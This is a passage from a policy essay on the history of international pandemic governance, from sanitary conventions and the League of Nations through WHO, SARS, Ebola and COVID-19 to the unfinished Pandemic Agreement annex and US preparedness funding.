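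It is less clear that the conventions saved many lives. Koch called the cholera treaties superfluous in 1894, arguing that each country should stamp out the disease at home. Fidler agrees that domestic sanitary reform did more than the treaties to reduce illness and death in many Western countries. But the conferences did lead to permanent bodies. Countries in the Americas founded a sanitary bureau in 1902, and in 1907 a group of mainly European countries created the Office International d'Hygiène Publique in Paris, which could distribute information but not act against disease.

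### Influenza, typhus and the League of Nations

In 1911 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* called the detention of ships and men "a thing of the past", a line that *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A* quotes as a sign of people's confidence. Seven years later influenza infected perhaps half the world, and most of the deaths came within four months in the autumn of 1918. Saunders-Hastings and Krewski (2016) find little meaningful coordination between governments in *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*. Even countries that required doctors to report certain diseases had not listed influenza, so officials tended to ignore the early stages of local outbreaks.

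Saunders-Hastings and Krewski also credit the pandemic with creating an urgency that led to more international cooperation. It may have contributed, but there is much more direct evidence for the influence of typhus, which was spreading through Poland at the same time and killed a tiny fraction as many people.

*The Maturation of the International Health Crisis Response* (Anstead, 2024) describes in detail the typhus epidemic in Poland, which had just regained independence. Millions of refugees and returning prisoners were crossing the country, many carrying the lice that spread the disease, and recorded cases reached 231,000 in 1919. In April that year, Red Cross experts meeting in Cannes warned the Allied leaders, and they soon founded a League of Red Cross Societies to fight disease. By November, its director had admitted that typhus was beyond its means. In January 1920, the Polish prime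 minister took the bacteriologist Ludwik Rajchman to the first session of the League of Nations to plead for help, but the League did nothing.

A conference in London that April proposed a large campaign against typhus. It also proposed a permanent health organisation within the League, modelled on the International Labour Office, according to *War on Disease* (1920), a report in a British hospital journal. By June the League had set up an Epidemic Commission.

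The League announced that it needed £3.25 million and asked each country for a share based on its risk of infection and its ability to pay. It asked Germany for the largest share, £579,000, although Germany did not join the League until 1926. The responses closely fit Olson's theory of collective action. Australia, New Zealand and Japan declined because they were too far away to be at risk. Britain and France each offered £50,000, but only if three other countries did the same. The commission's head resigned in July out of frustration over money.

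The commission nevertheless worked in five countries until the end of 1923. *Assistance and not mere relief* (1995), a chapter in a book edited by the historian Paul Weindling, says it played a large part in creating the League's Health Organisation in 1923. Typhus in Poland had fallen close to its pre-war level by 1924. Anstead attributes this to several causes, including the end of the refugee movements, foreign food aid and a better-run Polish campaign, so the decline can't be credited to the commission alone.

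Several differences probably explain why typhus led to an institution and influenza did not. Influenza had mostly passed by the time the League started work in January 1920, whereas typhus was still spreading. Scientists had known since 1909 that lice carried typhus, so governments could buy soap, steam disinfectors and hospital beds to fight it, but nobody knew what caused influenza. Typhus also seemed to be advancing on Western Europe from one direction. In *An Address to the Kensington Branch of the League of Nations Union* in 1921, William Collins, a British doctor and politician, urged wealthier nations to help on "prudential grounds" if not out of altruism.

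The secretary of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American funder of health work, disagreed with this reasoning. He argued that typhus had always existed in Poland and no more deserved international action than measles in England did.

The comparison fits poorly with Chatham House's view that lasting reform is most likely when harm falls on all the major powers alike, as it did with influenza. Fear of a future epidemic seems to have moved governments more than grief over a past one.

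The League wanted to absorb the Paris office, but *International health work* (2011), by the historian Iris Borowy, recounts that France and the United States refused. The new Health Organisation therefore had a rival in Europe from the start. It did its best work on technical matters. By the mid-1930s it had set international standards for many vitamins, hormones and antitoxins, and 31 countries had officially adopted them. It also trained more than 250 malaria specialists between 1926 and 1930. But it had neither the money nor the mandate for large campaigns, and the Depression cut its budget sharply.

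### WHO and the rule that silence means consent

No epidemic triggered the creation of WHO. Delegates from Brazil and China proposed a new health organisation at the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations. Sixty-one states signed its constitution in New York in July 1946, and the constitution entered into force on 7 April 1948. Borowy traces WHO's broad idea of health to the League's health organisation. Governments were rebuilding the whole international system, which made it easier to close the Paris office and end the old rivalry. The American bureau continued as WHO's regional office.

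An interim commission was working before the World Health Organization's constitution took effect. It helped get vaccine to Egypt in 1947, when cholera killed about 20,000 people there. The United States joined the organization in 1948, but Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice.

WHO's founders also dealt with a weakness of the sanitary conventions, which was that states had ratified different ones at different times. Fidler notes that in 1947 the US State Department complained that many states were bound only by obsolete conventions or by none. WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations against the spread of disease. Unlike an ordinary treaty, which binds only the states that join it, these regulations bind every member that does not object within a set period. The Assembly adopted its first regulations in 1951, and they took effect the next year.

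The regulations covered six diseases: cholera, plague, smallpox, typhus, relapsing fever and yellow fever. The list never included influenza, and by 1981 the Assembly had reduced it to three diseases.

### Two influenza pandemics with few consequences

WHO did have a network of laboratories that tracked influenza, begun in the late 1940s. Early in 1957 a new strain spread through China. The communist government did not belong to WHO, and the outside world learned of the outbreak only when it reached Hong Kong in April. Maurice Hilleman, an American army microbiologist, read about it in a newspaper, obtained samples and persuaded manufacturers to start on a vaccine. American companies made about 40 million doses that year, but most other countries got little or no vaccine in time. In 1968 another strain spread from Hong Kong, and the vaccine was again late.

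The Assembly revised the regulations in 1969, while the virus that caused the second pandemic was still circulating, so governments had an excellent chance to respond. The Assembly gave the regulations their present name, the International Health Regulations, but put influenza on a separate list of diseases that countries should only keep under surveillance.

The death toll does not easily explain the lack of reaction, since it was more than a thousand times that of SARS. Both pandemics probably looked to most people like very bad flu seasons. Nobody had a proposal ready to put forward in a crisis, and the laboratories had identified the virus, as they were supposed to. The gap still matters. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, reports modelling that puts the expected yearly losses from pandemic influenza at roughly double those from new coronaviruses.

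### SARS and the new regulations

By the 1990s the regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and many didn't report even those. They had reason to fear the economic damage. Peru lost hundreds of millions of dollars in trade and tourism after reporting cholera in 1991. An outbreak of plague in the Indian city of Surat in 1994 killed about 50 people and cost the country nearly $2 billion. In May 1995, during an Ebola outbreak in Zaire that the regulations didn't require any country to report, the Assembly asked WHO to revise them.

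Under WHO's first draft, in 1998, countries would have reported groups of symptoms, such as fever with bleeding, without waiting for a laboratory to identify the disease. A trial in about twenty countries went badly because officials could not tell from a list of symptoms whether an outbreak threatened other countries. Member states rejected symptom-based reporting, along with a proposed committee to arbitrate disputes over violations. Writing in 2001, Fidler could not tell what form the new rules would take.

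Meanwhile, WHO was changing its practice without changing the law. From 1997 a Canadian system searched news reports for signs of outbreaks, and WHO asked governments about what the system found. In 2000 WHO set up a network of institutions that could send experts to an outbreak quickly. Its staff were also working on the idea of reporting any event that might be an international emergency, whatever the disease.

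SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease in Guangdong. China reported 305 cases the next day but said the outbreak was coming under control. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

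WHO issued a global alert about SARS on 12 March 2003. In April it advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Guangdong, Beijing and Toronto, among other places, although the regulations gave it no clear authority to do so. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew the advice on Toronto within a week. On 20 April China admitted that Beijing had far more cases than it had reported, and dismissed its health minister and the city's mayor. Health workers had stopped the outbreak by July. They were lucky that people with SARS were most infectious when they were very ill, so isolating patients worked.

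In May 2003 the Assembly endorsed WHO's use of unofficial reports and set up a group to negotiate the revision. WHO circulated a full draft in January 2004. States adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005, and they took effect on 15 June 2007, a little over four years after the global alert and twelve years after the original request.

They changed the old system in three main ways:

1. Countries must report any event that may be an international emergency. Officials ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to two of these is yes, the country has 24 hours to notify WHO. As *After 2015* explains, countries must always report smallpox, polio, SARS and new types of human influenza.
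2. WHO may act on unofficial reports. It asks the government concerned for confirmation and can share the information with other countries if the government won't cooperate.
3. The head of WHO can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected country objects. WHO then makes recommendations, which are not binding.

*After 2015* gives SARS some of the credit for both the scope and the timing of the revision. The effect on timing is clearer, since the talks had drifted for eight years before the outbreak and finished two years after it. Most of the ideas behind the wider scope predated SARS. By 2003 WHO had a failed draft to learn from and several years' experience of using unofficial reports, though it had no finished treaty text. SARS showed that the informal system worked and that a government could undermine it by keeping quiet.

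The outbreak also hurt some of the world's richest cities, which may explain why so few deaths had so much effect. WHO had just issued costly travel advice on its own initiative, which gave governments a further reason to set a procedure for such decisions. Bird flu, which began killing people in Vietnam and Thailand in early 2004, added to the pressure.

WHO still had no power to enforce the rules, and disputes went to arbitration only if both sides agreed. Every country also promised that by 2012 it would develop the laboratories and staff needed to detect outbreaks, but nobody committed to pay for this in poor countries. By 2014, only 64 countries had told WHO they had done it.

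### What worked in 2009

The reporting system had its first large test in April 2009 and worked as its designers had hoped. American laboratories identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in two children in California, and the United States notified WHO within days. On 25 April, after more severe cases in Mexico, WHO declared the first emergency under the new rules. The old rules would not have required either country to report influenza.

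Other countries were less reliable in showing the restraint they had promised. Several banned pork from affected countries although eating it posed no risk, and Egypt ordered the slaughter of all its pigs. Rich countries had also contracted in advance for most of the vaccine. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 poorer countries, but most arrived after the pandemic had peaked.

The pandemic turned out to be mild. *After 2015* gives an estimate of 280,000 deaths, within the usual range for a year of seasonal flu. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some alleged that drug companies had influenced the organization. Fox points out that people remembered the episode as an overreaction, even though later evidence suggested that early counts had missed many deaths.

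A review committee chaired by the American doctor Harvey Fineberg reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence and that the regulations had helped, but that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. It recommended a reserve of health workers who could go to any country and a contingency fund of about $100 million. Governments created neither, but that same month they adopted an agreement, limited to influenza, under which countries share viruses and manufacturers set aside some pandemic vaccine for WHO. Negotiations had begun in 2007, after Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected to be unable to afford the resulting vaccines.

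### Ebola and the reforms of 2015 to 2017

In March 2014 Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola that had begun the previous December. By the end of June, according to Anstead, there had been 759 cases and 467 deaths in three West African countries, making it already the largest Ebola outbreak on record. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August and published its response plan on 28 August. Cases eventually reached 28,616.

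The regulations had worked in 2009 largely because the virus turned up in countries with good laboratories. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had few doctors and almost none of the capacity the regulations called for. WHO had also cut its outbreak staff after the financial crisis. Its emergency declaration brought no money, and about a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel restrictions that went beyond its advice, which made it harder to get health workers to the affected countries.

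This time the Assembly drew on the proposals from 2011. In May 2015 it approved a contingency fund with a target of $100 million, the sum the Fineberg committee had suggested four years earlier. That the proposal was adopted only after a second crisis is consistent with Kingdon's account of policymaking. A new Health Emergencies Programme, which gave WHO a single chain of command for outbreaks, began work in July 2016.

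The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) dealt with a different failure, the neglect of vaccines that were unlikely to make money. By 2005 Canadian government scientists had developed an Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys, but it sat largely unused because no company expected to profit from it. Doctors could not start a trial in Guinea until March 2015, when the epidemic was already shrinking. The vaccine worked very well. That July three vaccine experts proposed a global fund to carry such vaccines through early trials, and in January 2017 Germany, Japan, Norway and two charitable foundations launched CEPI with $460 million. Creating it did not require a treaty or the agreement of WHO's members.

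The next Ebola outbreaks, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tested the new arrangements. On 8 May 2018 the government declared an outbreak in the north-west. WHO released money from the contingency fund the same day, and vaccination began within two weeks. The outbreak was over by late July, after 33 deaths.

A second outbreak began that August in the east, where armed groups attacked clinics. Health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people, but the disease killed nearly 2,300. Although money now arrived faster, WHO's expert committee still declined three times to recommend declaring an emergency. It made that recommendation only in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began.

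Another post-Ebola fund failed this test. In 2017 the World Bank set up an insurance scheme to pay poor countries quickly in an epidemic. For Ebola, it would pay only after at least 250 deaths, including 20 in a second country. The Congolese outbreak killed far more than 250 people but hardly spread across the border, so the insurance paid nothing. CEPI was more flexible. It had set out to develop vaccines against a short list of known diseases, including MERS, a relative of SARS. Within two weeks of the publication of the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020, it was paying for work on COVID-19 vaccines.

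## COVID-19: a very large crisis and a slow, partial result

The vaccine work that CEPI began funding in January 2020 was the quickest part of the response to COVID-19. Britain started vaccinating people that December, less than a year after WHO declared an international emergency. Lasting institutions took much longer. SARS led to new binding regulations within 27 months of WHO's alert. COVID-19 killed far more people. *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Sirleaf, 2024) cites an estimate of 28.5 million excess deaths, or deaths beyond those expected in normal times. Yet governments took 52 months to amend the same regulations, and a treaty they negotiated alongside the amendments was still not open for signature in December 2026.

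| Result | Agreed | Months after WHO's declaration | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVAX | April 2020 | 3 | The agencies running it and willing donors |
| Pandemic Fund | September 2022 | 31 | The World Bank and willing donors |
| Amended International Health Regulations | June 2024 | 52 | WHO's members, each of which could opt out |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | May 2025 | 64 | WHO's members, then 60 ratifications |
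| Annex on sharing pathogens | Planned for May 2027 | 88, if on time | WHO's members |

### Emergency programmes and lasting results

COVAX was a scheme for sharing vaccines. WHO ran it with CEPI and Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines for poor countries. Countries at every income level were supposed to pool their orders to spread the risk that any one vaccine failed. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for the doses of 92 poorer members. Each member would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for a fifth of its people.

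The plan depended on rich countries buying mainly through COVAX, but they could get vaccines sooner by dealing with manufacturers directly, and most of them did. In the spring of 2021 India, home to COVAX's main supplier, held back vaccine exports to fight its own epidemic. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. It closed at the end of 2023, having delivered nearly two billion.

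COVAX was set up quickly because CEPI and Gavi already existed. Its founders meant it to end with the emergency, so it was not an institution in the sense used here. But Gavi still held about $4 billion of COVAX money in mid-2024, according to Clark and Sirleaf.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, was the first sizeable new global institution. It gives poorer countries grants to improve their laboratories, disease surveillance and health workforce. The United States proposed the fund, which had raised about $2 billion in voluntary contributions by April 2024.

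The Assembly adopted the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. They create a "pandemic emergency", a higher alert level than the existing international emergency, and require each country to name a national authority to carry out the regulations. They also set up a mechanism to coordinate funding. Like earlier versions of the regulations, the amendments did not need ratification, and they took effect in September 2025. The United States, which was already leaving WHO, had rejected them that July.

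### What the Independent Panel asked for

In May 2020 the Assembly asked for an independent review of the response. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, chaired the resulting Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The panel published its recommendations in May 2021, and three years later the chairs graded what governments had done about them.

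| Recommendation, May 2021 | Result by June 2024 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable benchmarks for preparedness | WHO published them in December 2023 | Green |
| WHO can publish outbreak information without a government's approval | Amended regulations | Green |
| A framework convention within six months | Still under negotiation | Orange |
| $10–15 billion a year for preparedness and up to $100 billion for emergencies | Pandemic Fund, with about $2 billion in total, and no emergency money | Orange |
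| A council of national leaders on health threats | None | Red |
| WHO can investigate outbreak sites at short notice | None | Red |
| A single seven-year term for WHO's head | No meaningful discussion | Red |

Clark and Sirleaf marked the whole subject of accountability red. They graded 28 recommendations on other subjects, of which two were green and seven red. They could not find enough information to grade three.

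WHO's own staff could write the benchmarks. The other green grade looks generous, because WHO already had much of this power under the 2005 regulations. Governments refused the proposal to let foreign investigators into their territory at short notice. Nuclear negotiators met the same resistance to inspections in the 1940s and 1990s.

The chairs were assessing the response to their own advice, some of which was very ambitious. For example, a convention within six months would have been nearly as quick as the Chernobyl conventions, even though the subject was much harder and there was no draft to start from. The record is still useful because it shows what a well-informed group wanted before anyone knew what governments would accept.

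### What the Agreement requires

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a treaty on preventing pandemics, preparing for them and sharing the products needed to fight them. It contains many duties, most of them heavily qualified (WHO, 2025). Each party must develop and carry out plans for prevention and surveillance, but "subject to the availability of resources". It must strengthen its health system "within the means and resources at its disposal". It must also promote the transfer of vaccine technology "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. One of the firmer duties is to have a policy on conditions for public research funding.

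The agreement's later articles ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) cover money and enforcement. Parties must "maintain or increase" their own spending on preparedness, but only as necessary and within available resources. They must report on what they have done, and a "non-punitive" review mechanism will be able to make non-binding recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree. A party can give notice to leave once two years have passed since it joined, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice.

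Article 12 is much more concrete. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. For example, a company making 50 million doses a week would aim to supply 10 million to WHO, including at least 5 million free. WHO would distribute the products according to need. It would have contracts in place before a pandemic began, whereas COVAX had to join the queue for doses after COVID-19 was already spreading.

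This part of the treaty cannot work yet because governments left the details to an annex that they have not finished. Chatham House complains that the Agreement's guidance on fair access and long-term financing is missing or non-binding. This is right about financing, but whether it is right about access depends on what the annex eventually contains.

### A large majority and an unfinished annex

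Slovakia forced a committee vote on the Agreement on 19 May 2025. Its prime minister, a sceptic of COVID-19 vaccines, had demanded that Slovakia challenge the adoption, according to *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement* (2025), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu. In the vote, 124 countries were in favour and none against. IISD lists eleven abstentions: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. Some objected to the lack of consensus, and others worried about sovereignty. Another 46 countries were absent, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries in the talks. The United States took no part. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus the next day.

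The pandemic agreement still cannot be signed because its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing is unfinished. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would share vaccines, money and other benefits in return. Article 12 puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing", but governments disagree about what this means in practice.

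Much of the dispute is about when a company becomes legally bound to share benefits. Developing countries want companies to sign a standard contract before they receive a sample or sequence. They also want users to register, so that a country can trace who has used its data. At the May 2026 Assembly, Namibia warned against a text that used "shall" for sharing pathogens but "where available" for sharing benefits. According to *WHA79*, a Third World Network report (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), one of the main reasons for the delay is that developed countries are reluctant to accept a contract before access.

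Genetic sequences make the problem harder than it was when Indonesia withheld flu samples in 2007. Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online in January 2020, and companies started designing vaccines from it without waiting for a sample. Once a sequence is in an open database, the country that supplied it has little left to bargain with. But open access let laboratories around the world start work at once, and a registration system could slow such work. Some governments have proposed combining open and controlled access. Pakistan's delegate said this hybrid would protect the privileges of a few manufacturers and give developing countries little more than goodwill.

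*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a "federated model" that African countries have proposed. Samples and data would stay under the control of the country or region that supplied them. To use them, a manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement there and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. This would give supplying countries more control, but companies might have to deal with several authorities during an emergency.

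Governments were supposed to finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly but did not. The Assembly extended the talks for up to a year and allowed for a special session in 2026 if governments finished early. The EU's *WHA79* (2026) statement said that several issues needed significant further discussion.

Negotiators met again in September without reaching consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, another Third World Network report, found signs of convergence and delegations that saw no reason to rush. One of the Agreement's original architects, however, warned against delay that month, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair announced considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*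 (2026). WHO's target is still May 2027.

As of early December 2026, the Agreement has no signatures or ratifications because its unfinished annex is holding up the rest of the treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, took effect without the hardest part of its subject. Developing countries had a good reason to want the Agreement tied to the annex, since rich countries might otherwise have brought the rest into force and lost interest in the annex.

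### Testing the explanations

Chatham House blames the poor result on the disputed origin of the virus, politicised expertise, competition for vaccines and an already weak WHO. Other possible causes are fatigue and the number of governments that had to agree. Most of these played some part, but they explain different failures, and several were also present after SARS or Chernobyl.

Governments still disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. The UN Security Council did not pass a resolution on the pandemic until July 2020, largely because China and the United States were quarrelling and could not agree on whether to mention WHO. The quarrel may also have made governments less willing to give WHO access to outbreak sites.

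Concealment and blame do not always prevent reform. Reform followed both Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union hid at first, and SARS, whose extent China hid. Both governments became more open within months, whereas WHO's experts were still asking China for data on the origin of COVID-19 years later. The dispute over that origin does little to explain the delay since 2024. Clark and Sirleaf report that the talks stalled that year over what share of vaccines poorer countries would get, how to prevent animal diseases from spreading to people, and who would pay for that prevention.

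Distrust of experts affected the wording of the Agreement more than the vote on it. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge* (2025) recounts that, during the negotiations, people spread false claims online that WHO was trying to take control of countries. Article 22 now states that WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. Even Slovakia abstained rather than voting against the Agreement. Distrust could have a larger effect once the treaty goes to national parliaments. The American government cited sovereignty when it rejected the amended regulations, and the same objection may come up in some of those debates.

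Competition for vaccines best explains why the annex is unfinished, because it is what the parties are arguing about. Clark and Sirleaf cite a study estimating that sharing vaccines more fairly would have saved 1.3 million lives in low- and middle-income countries, and they say mistrust over unequal sharing created serious roadblocks in the talks. Their view fits what governments have said. Burkina Faso told the 2026 Assembly that COVID-19 had exposed the limits of voluntary commitments, and South Africa said that charity is not equity. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that virtually all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of the September talks called for contracts.

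This conflict began before COVID-19, as Indonesia's protest shows. The pandemic gave many more countries the same grievance and extended the dispute from influenza to every pathogen that might cause a pandemic.

Unequal access to vaccines explains the slow, partial result better than unequal harm does. Clark and Sirleaf write that the direct health effects were greatest in high-income countries, while the social and economic effects were worse in poorer ones. Powerful countries were hurt too, but once they had vaccines, their interests differed from those of countries still waiting for them. After Chernobyl, by contrast, a country gained nothing by withholding news of an accident from its neighbours' emergency services, and sharing the news did not use up anything scarce.

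WHO's weakness helps explain why countries responded to the pandemic so differently, but not why they were slow to change the rules. WHO had even less legal authority during SARS, which still led to reform. Its members also decide how strong it is, so if they leave it weak after a pandemic, that weakness is part of the result that needs explaining.

Fatigue probably weakened the Agreement somewhat. The Panel wanted national leaders to meet at the UN in 2021, but they didn't meet until September 2023, and only 13 heads of state or government took part. Later versions of the Agreement were weaker than the first full draft from early 2023. For example, negotiators dropped a proposal for countries to review one another's preparedness. But ordinary bargaining could also have weakened the text. If fading attention were the main problem, most of the results should have come early, but governments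 adopted both the amendments and the Agreement after the emergency was over.

The lack of an existing draft also mattered. After SARS, negotiators could draw on several years of work on the regulations, but in 2020 no comparable text existed for a treaty on sharing vaccines. The first full draft appeared three years after WHO's declaration. Clark and Sirleaf add that negotiators began working through the text line by line only in March 2024, two months before their original deadline.

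Measures that fewer parties could veto generally came sooner. COVAX and the Pandemic Fund needed only willing partners, and they came first. Single governments also acted quickly. Britain announced a new health security agency in August 2020, and the European Commission set up an authority for emergency medicines and vaccines in September 2021. The amendments to the International Health Regulations needed the World Health Assembly's approval but no ratifications, and they took effect 15 months after adoption.

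The number of governments that had to agree explains less than the pattern suggests, because the results that needed fewer governments also required less of the others. Formally, no country could veto the Agreement. Adoption needed only two-thirds of those voting, so Slovakia could force a vote but not stop the treaty. In practice, governments have sought consensus on the annex because a treaty on sharing vaccines would achieve little without the countries that make them. Nearly all the same governments also had to agree on the regulations after SARS, and they did so in about two years. The conflict over vaccines and the lack of a draft to start from therefore probably explain more of the difference between the two cases than the number of governments does.

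### Was the response really slow?

The Agreement was arguably fast for a treaty. Negotiators finished it about three and a half years after the Assembly decided to begin. Clark and Sirleaf, who are impatient with the delay, concede that three years is a short time in multilateral negotiations. The closest comparison is the tobacco convention, which PAHO identifies as the only earlier treaty under the same article of WHO's constitution. It took slightly longer, from the Assembly's call for it in 1999 to its adoption in 2003. The reactor safety convention came eight years after Chernobyl.

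The size of the crisis may itself have delayed reform. SARS was over within four months of WHO's alert, and officials could then turn to reform. WHO did not end the COVID-19 emergency until May 2023, and Clark and Sirleaf note that the early summits dealt mainly with getting vaccines made and delivered. Governments adopted the SARS regulations about 22 months after that outbreak ended. They adopted the COVID-19 amendments 13 months after the emergency ended, and the Agreement 24 months after. By this count, the COVID-19 reforms do not look unusually slow. The count is generous to them because governments had been working on both texts before the emergency ended, but it suggests that a long disaster can use up the time and attention officials need for reform.

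The defence is much weaker for entry into force. The tobacco convention opened for signature within a month of its adoption and took effect in February 2005, 21 months after adoption. If governments adopt the annex in May 2027 and then take as long to ratify the Agreement, it will enter into force in early 2029, nine years after the emergency began. It could easily take longer, because it needs 60 ratifications and the tobacco convention needed 40. Clark and Sirleaf thought ratification might take three years or more, and Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, also expected it to take years.

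Another objection is that the treaty matters less than what countries can do for themselves. National governments managed most of the response to COVID-19, and their results varied widely. New Zealand, for instance, controlled the spread early. Clark and Sirleaf call national policies and investment "the first line of defence" and say that countries with well-defined plans and experience of earlier outbreaks did better. On this view, the years of talks in Geneva are a poor measure of how well prepared the world is.

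It is unclear whether national capacity has improved much. Ratings of that capacity made before the pandemic largely failed to predict how well countries would respond. By November 2023, 87 countries had completed a total of 115 national health security plans but had published only 15 of them, so outsiders could not check whether most of the plans reflected any lessons from COVID-19.

Some countries also cannot protect themselves alone. In mid-2024 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had more than 20,000 suspected cases of a dangerous form of mpox and about 1,000 deaths, mostly among children. Only two laboratories in the country could diagnose the disease, a failure of national capacity. But the country also had no vaccine to control the outbreak, although several rich countries had stockpiles.

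## Budgets, staffing and lapsed treaties: measuring neglect

People who work on epidemics often describe government spending on them as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which money and attention surge during an outbreak and fall soon after. Emergency money follows this cycle closely, but the ordinary budgets of permanent institutions mostly don't. Arms treaties lapse for quite different reasons.

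Writers on neglect tend not to distinguish between fading attention, deliberate political opposition and rivalry between great powers. Fading attention should produce gradual losses that nobody needs to argue for. Political opponents make sudden cuts, often soon after taking office, and defend them in public. Rivalry should mainly damage agreements between the rivals, each of which blames the other.

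A budget can also fall because a job is finished. The Nunn-Lugar programme, for example, had less to pay for once three of the countries it helped had no warheads left. Spending on a new programme can fall after the initial purchases, since a state that buys laboratory equipment one year doesn't need to buy it again the next.

### American preparedness grants

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress began using two programmes to pay states and hospitals to prepare for emergencies. The larger programme funds health departments through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helps pay nearly 6,000 staff. The smaller one supports planning and exercises by local groups of hospitals and other health organisations.

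The hospital money and the state grants have both shrunk a great deal. Trust for America's Health (2024), which campaigns for more public health spending, calculated that the hospital money fell from $515 million in fiscal year 2003 to $305 million in 2024, a cut of nearly two-thirds after inflation. Its *Nation's Chronic Lack of Investment in Public Health* (2022) reports that the state grants had fallen since 2002 by just over a fifth in cash and about half after inflation. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that Congress provided $735 million for states and $307 million for hospitals in 2026. These are almost the same cash amounts as in 2024, so inflation is still eroding them.

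The size of the decline depends on which figures one uses. States and other recipients got $654 million in 2024, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), although the budget line was $735 million. The definition behind the state grant figures also changes in 2016, and the first years include extra money for smallpox. Some of the decline is therefore the end of start-up spending, but that can hardly explain a fall lasting two decades.

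Funding in the first ten years fit the cycle of panic and neglect fairly well. It surged after the anthrax letters and was then cut as no second attack came. But later outbreaks did not bring new surges in these grants, and even COVID-19 added only tens of millions of dollars a year to the state programme. Congress preferred to respond with one-off emergency money, which shows the cycle clearly. CDC's programme for sequencing the genes of pathogens got a single payment of more than $1.7 billion in 2021, against a regular budget of $40 million a year. Congress put over $500 million into testing wastewater for viruses, and the White House then proposed $20 million for 2025.

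CDC's regular budget has been much steadier. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) puts its core funding at $6.5 billion to $8 billion a year from 2011 to 2021, with increases in 2022 and 2023 and about $9.2 billion a year since. Trust for America's Health's figures, in constant 2024 dollars, show a rise from $8.7 billion in 2019 to $9.2 billion in 2024. The agency's core budget was therefore about 5 per cent larger after the deadliest epidemic in a century than before it, which is a small increase rather than a bust.

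A steady budget can hide a large loss of capacity. Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports that CDC lost about 3,600 staff, or 28 per cent, between the end of the 2024 fiscal year and May 2026, while its funding stayed flat. Congress refused a proposal by President Donald Trump's administration to cut the agency's budget by about half, but the administration still cut staff and cancelled more than $12 billion in grants left over from the pandemic. States that sued recovered nearly 80 per cent of their money, according to McKillop and colleagues.

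Fading attention does not explain these losses. They began within months of a change of government, in a year with more measles cases than any since 1991, and officials defended them openly. The health department argued that the pandemic was over and the grants were a waste. That was reasonable for some of the grants, but about $8.9 billion of the grant money came from a programme that also paid for general disease surveillance and laboratories.

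None of these figures measures how well prepared the country is. The health department lists 19 capabilities that states and hospitals need in an emergency, but GAO found that the department does not collect information on whether they have them. Comparing budgets with need is also difficult, because the people who estimate the need usually also seek the funding. A federal group on emergency medicines estimated the shortfall at $66.9 billion up to 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026).

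### Aid for poorer countries

International health aid held at about $50 billion a year, in 2023 dollars, for seven or eight years before COVID-19. It rose to about $80 billion in 2021, then fell back to about $50 billion, according to a speaker at *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimates that aid dropped to $39.1 billion in 2025. Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports the institute's forecast of $36.2 billion for 2030.

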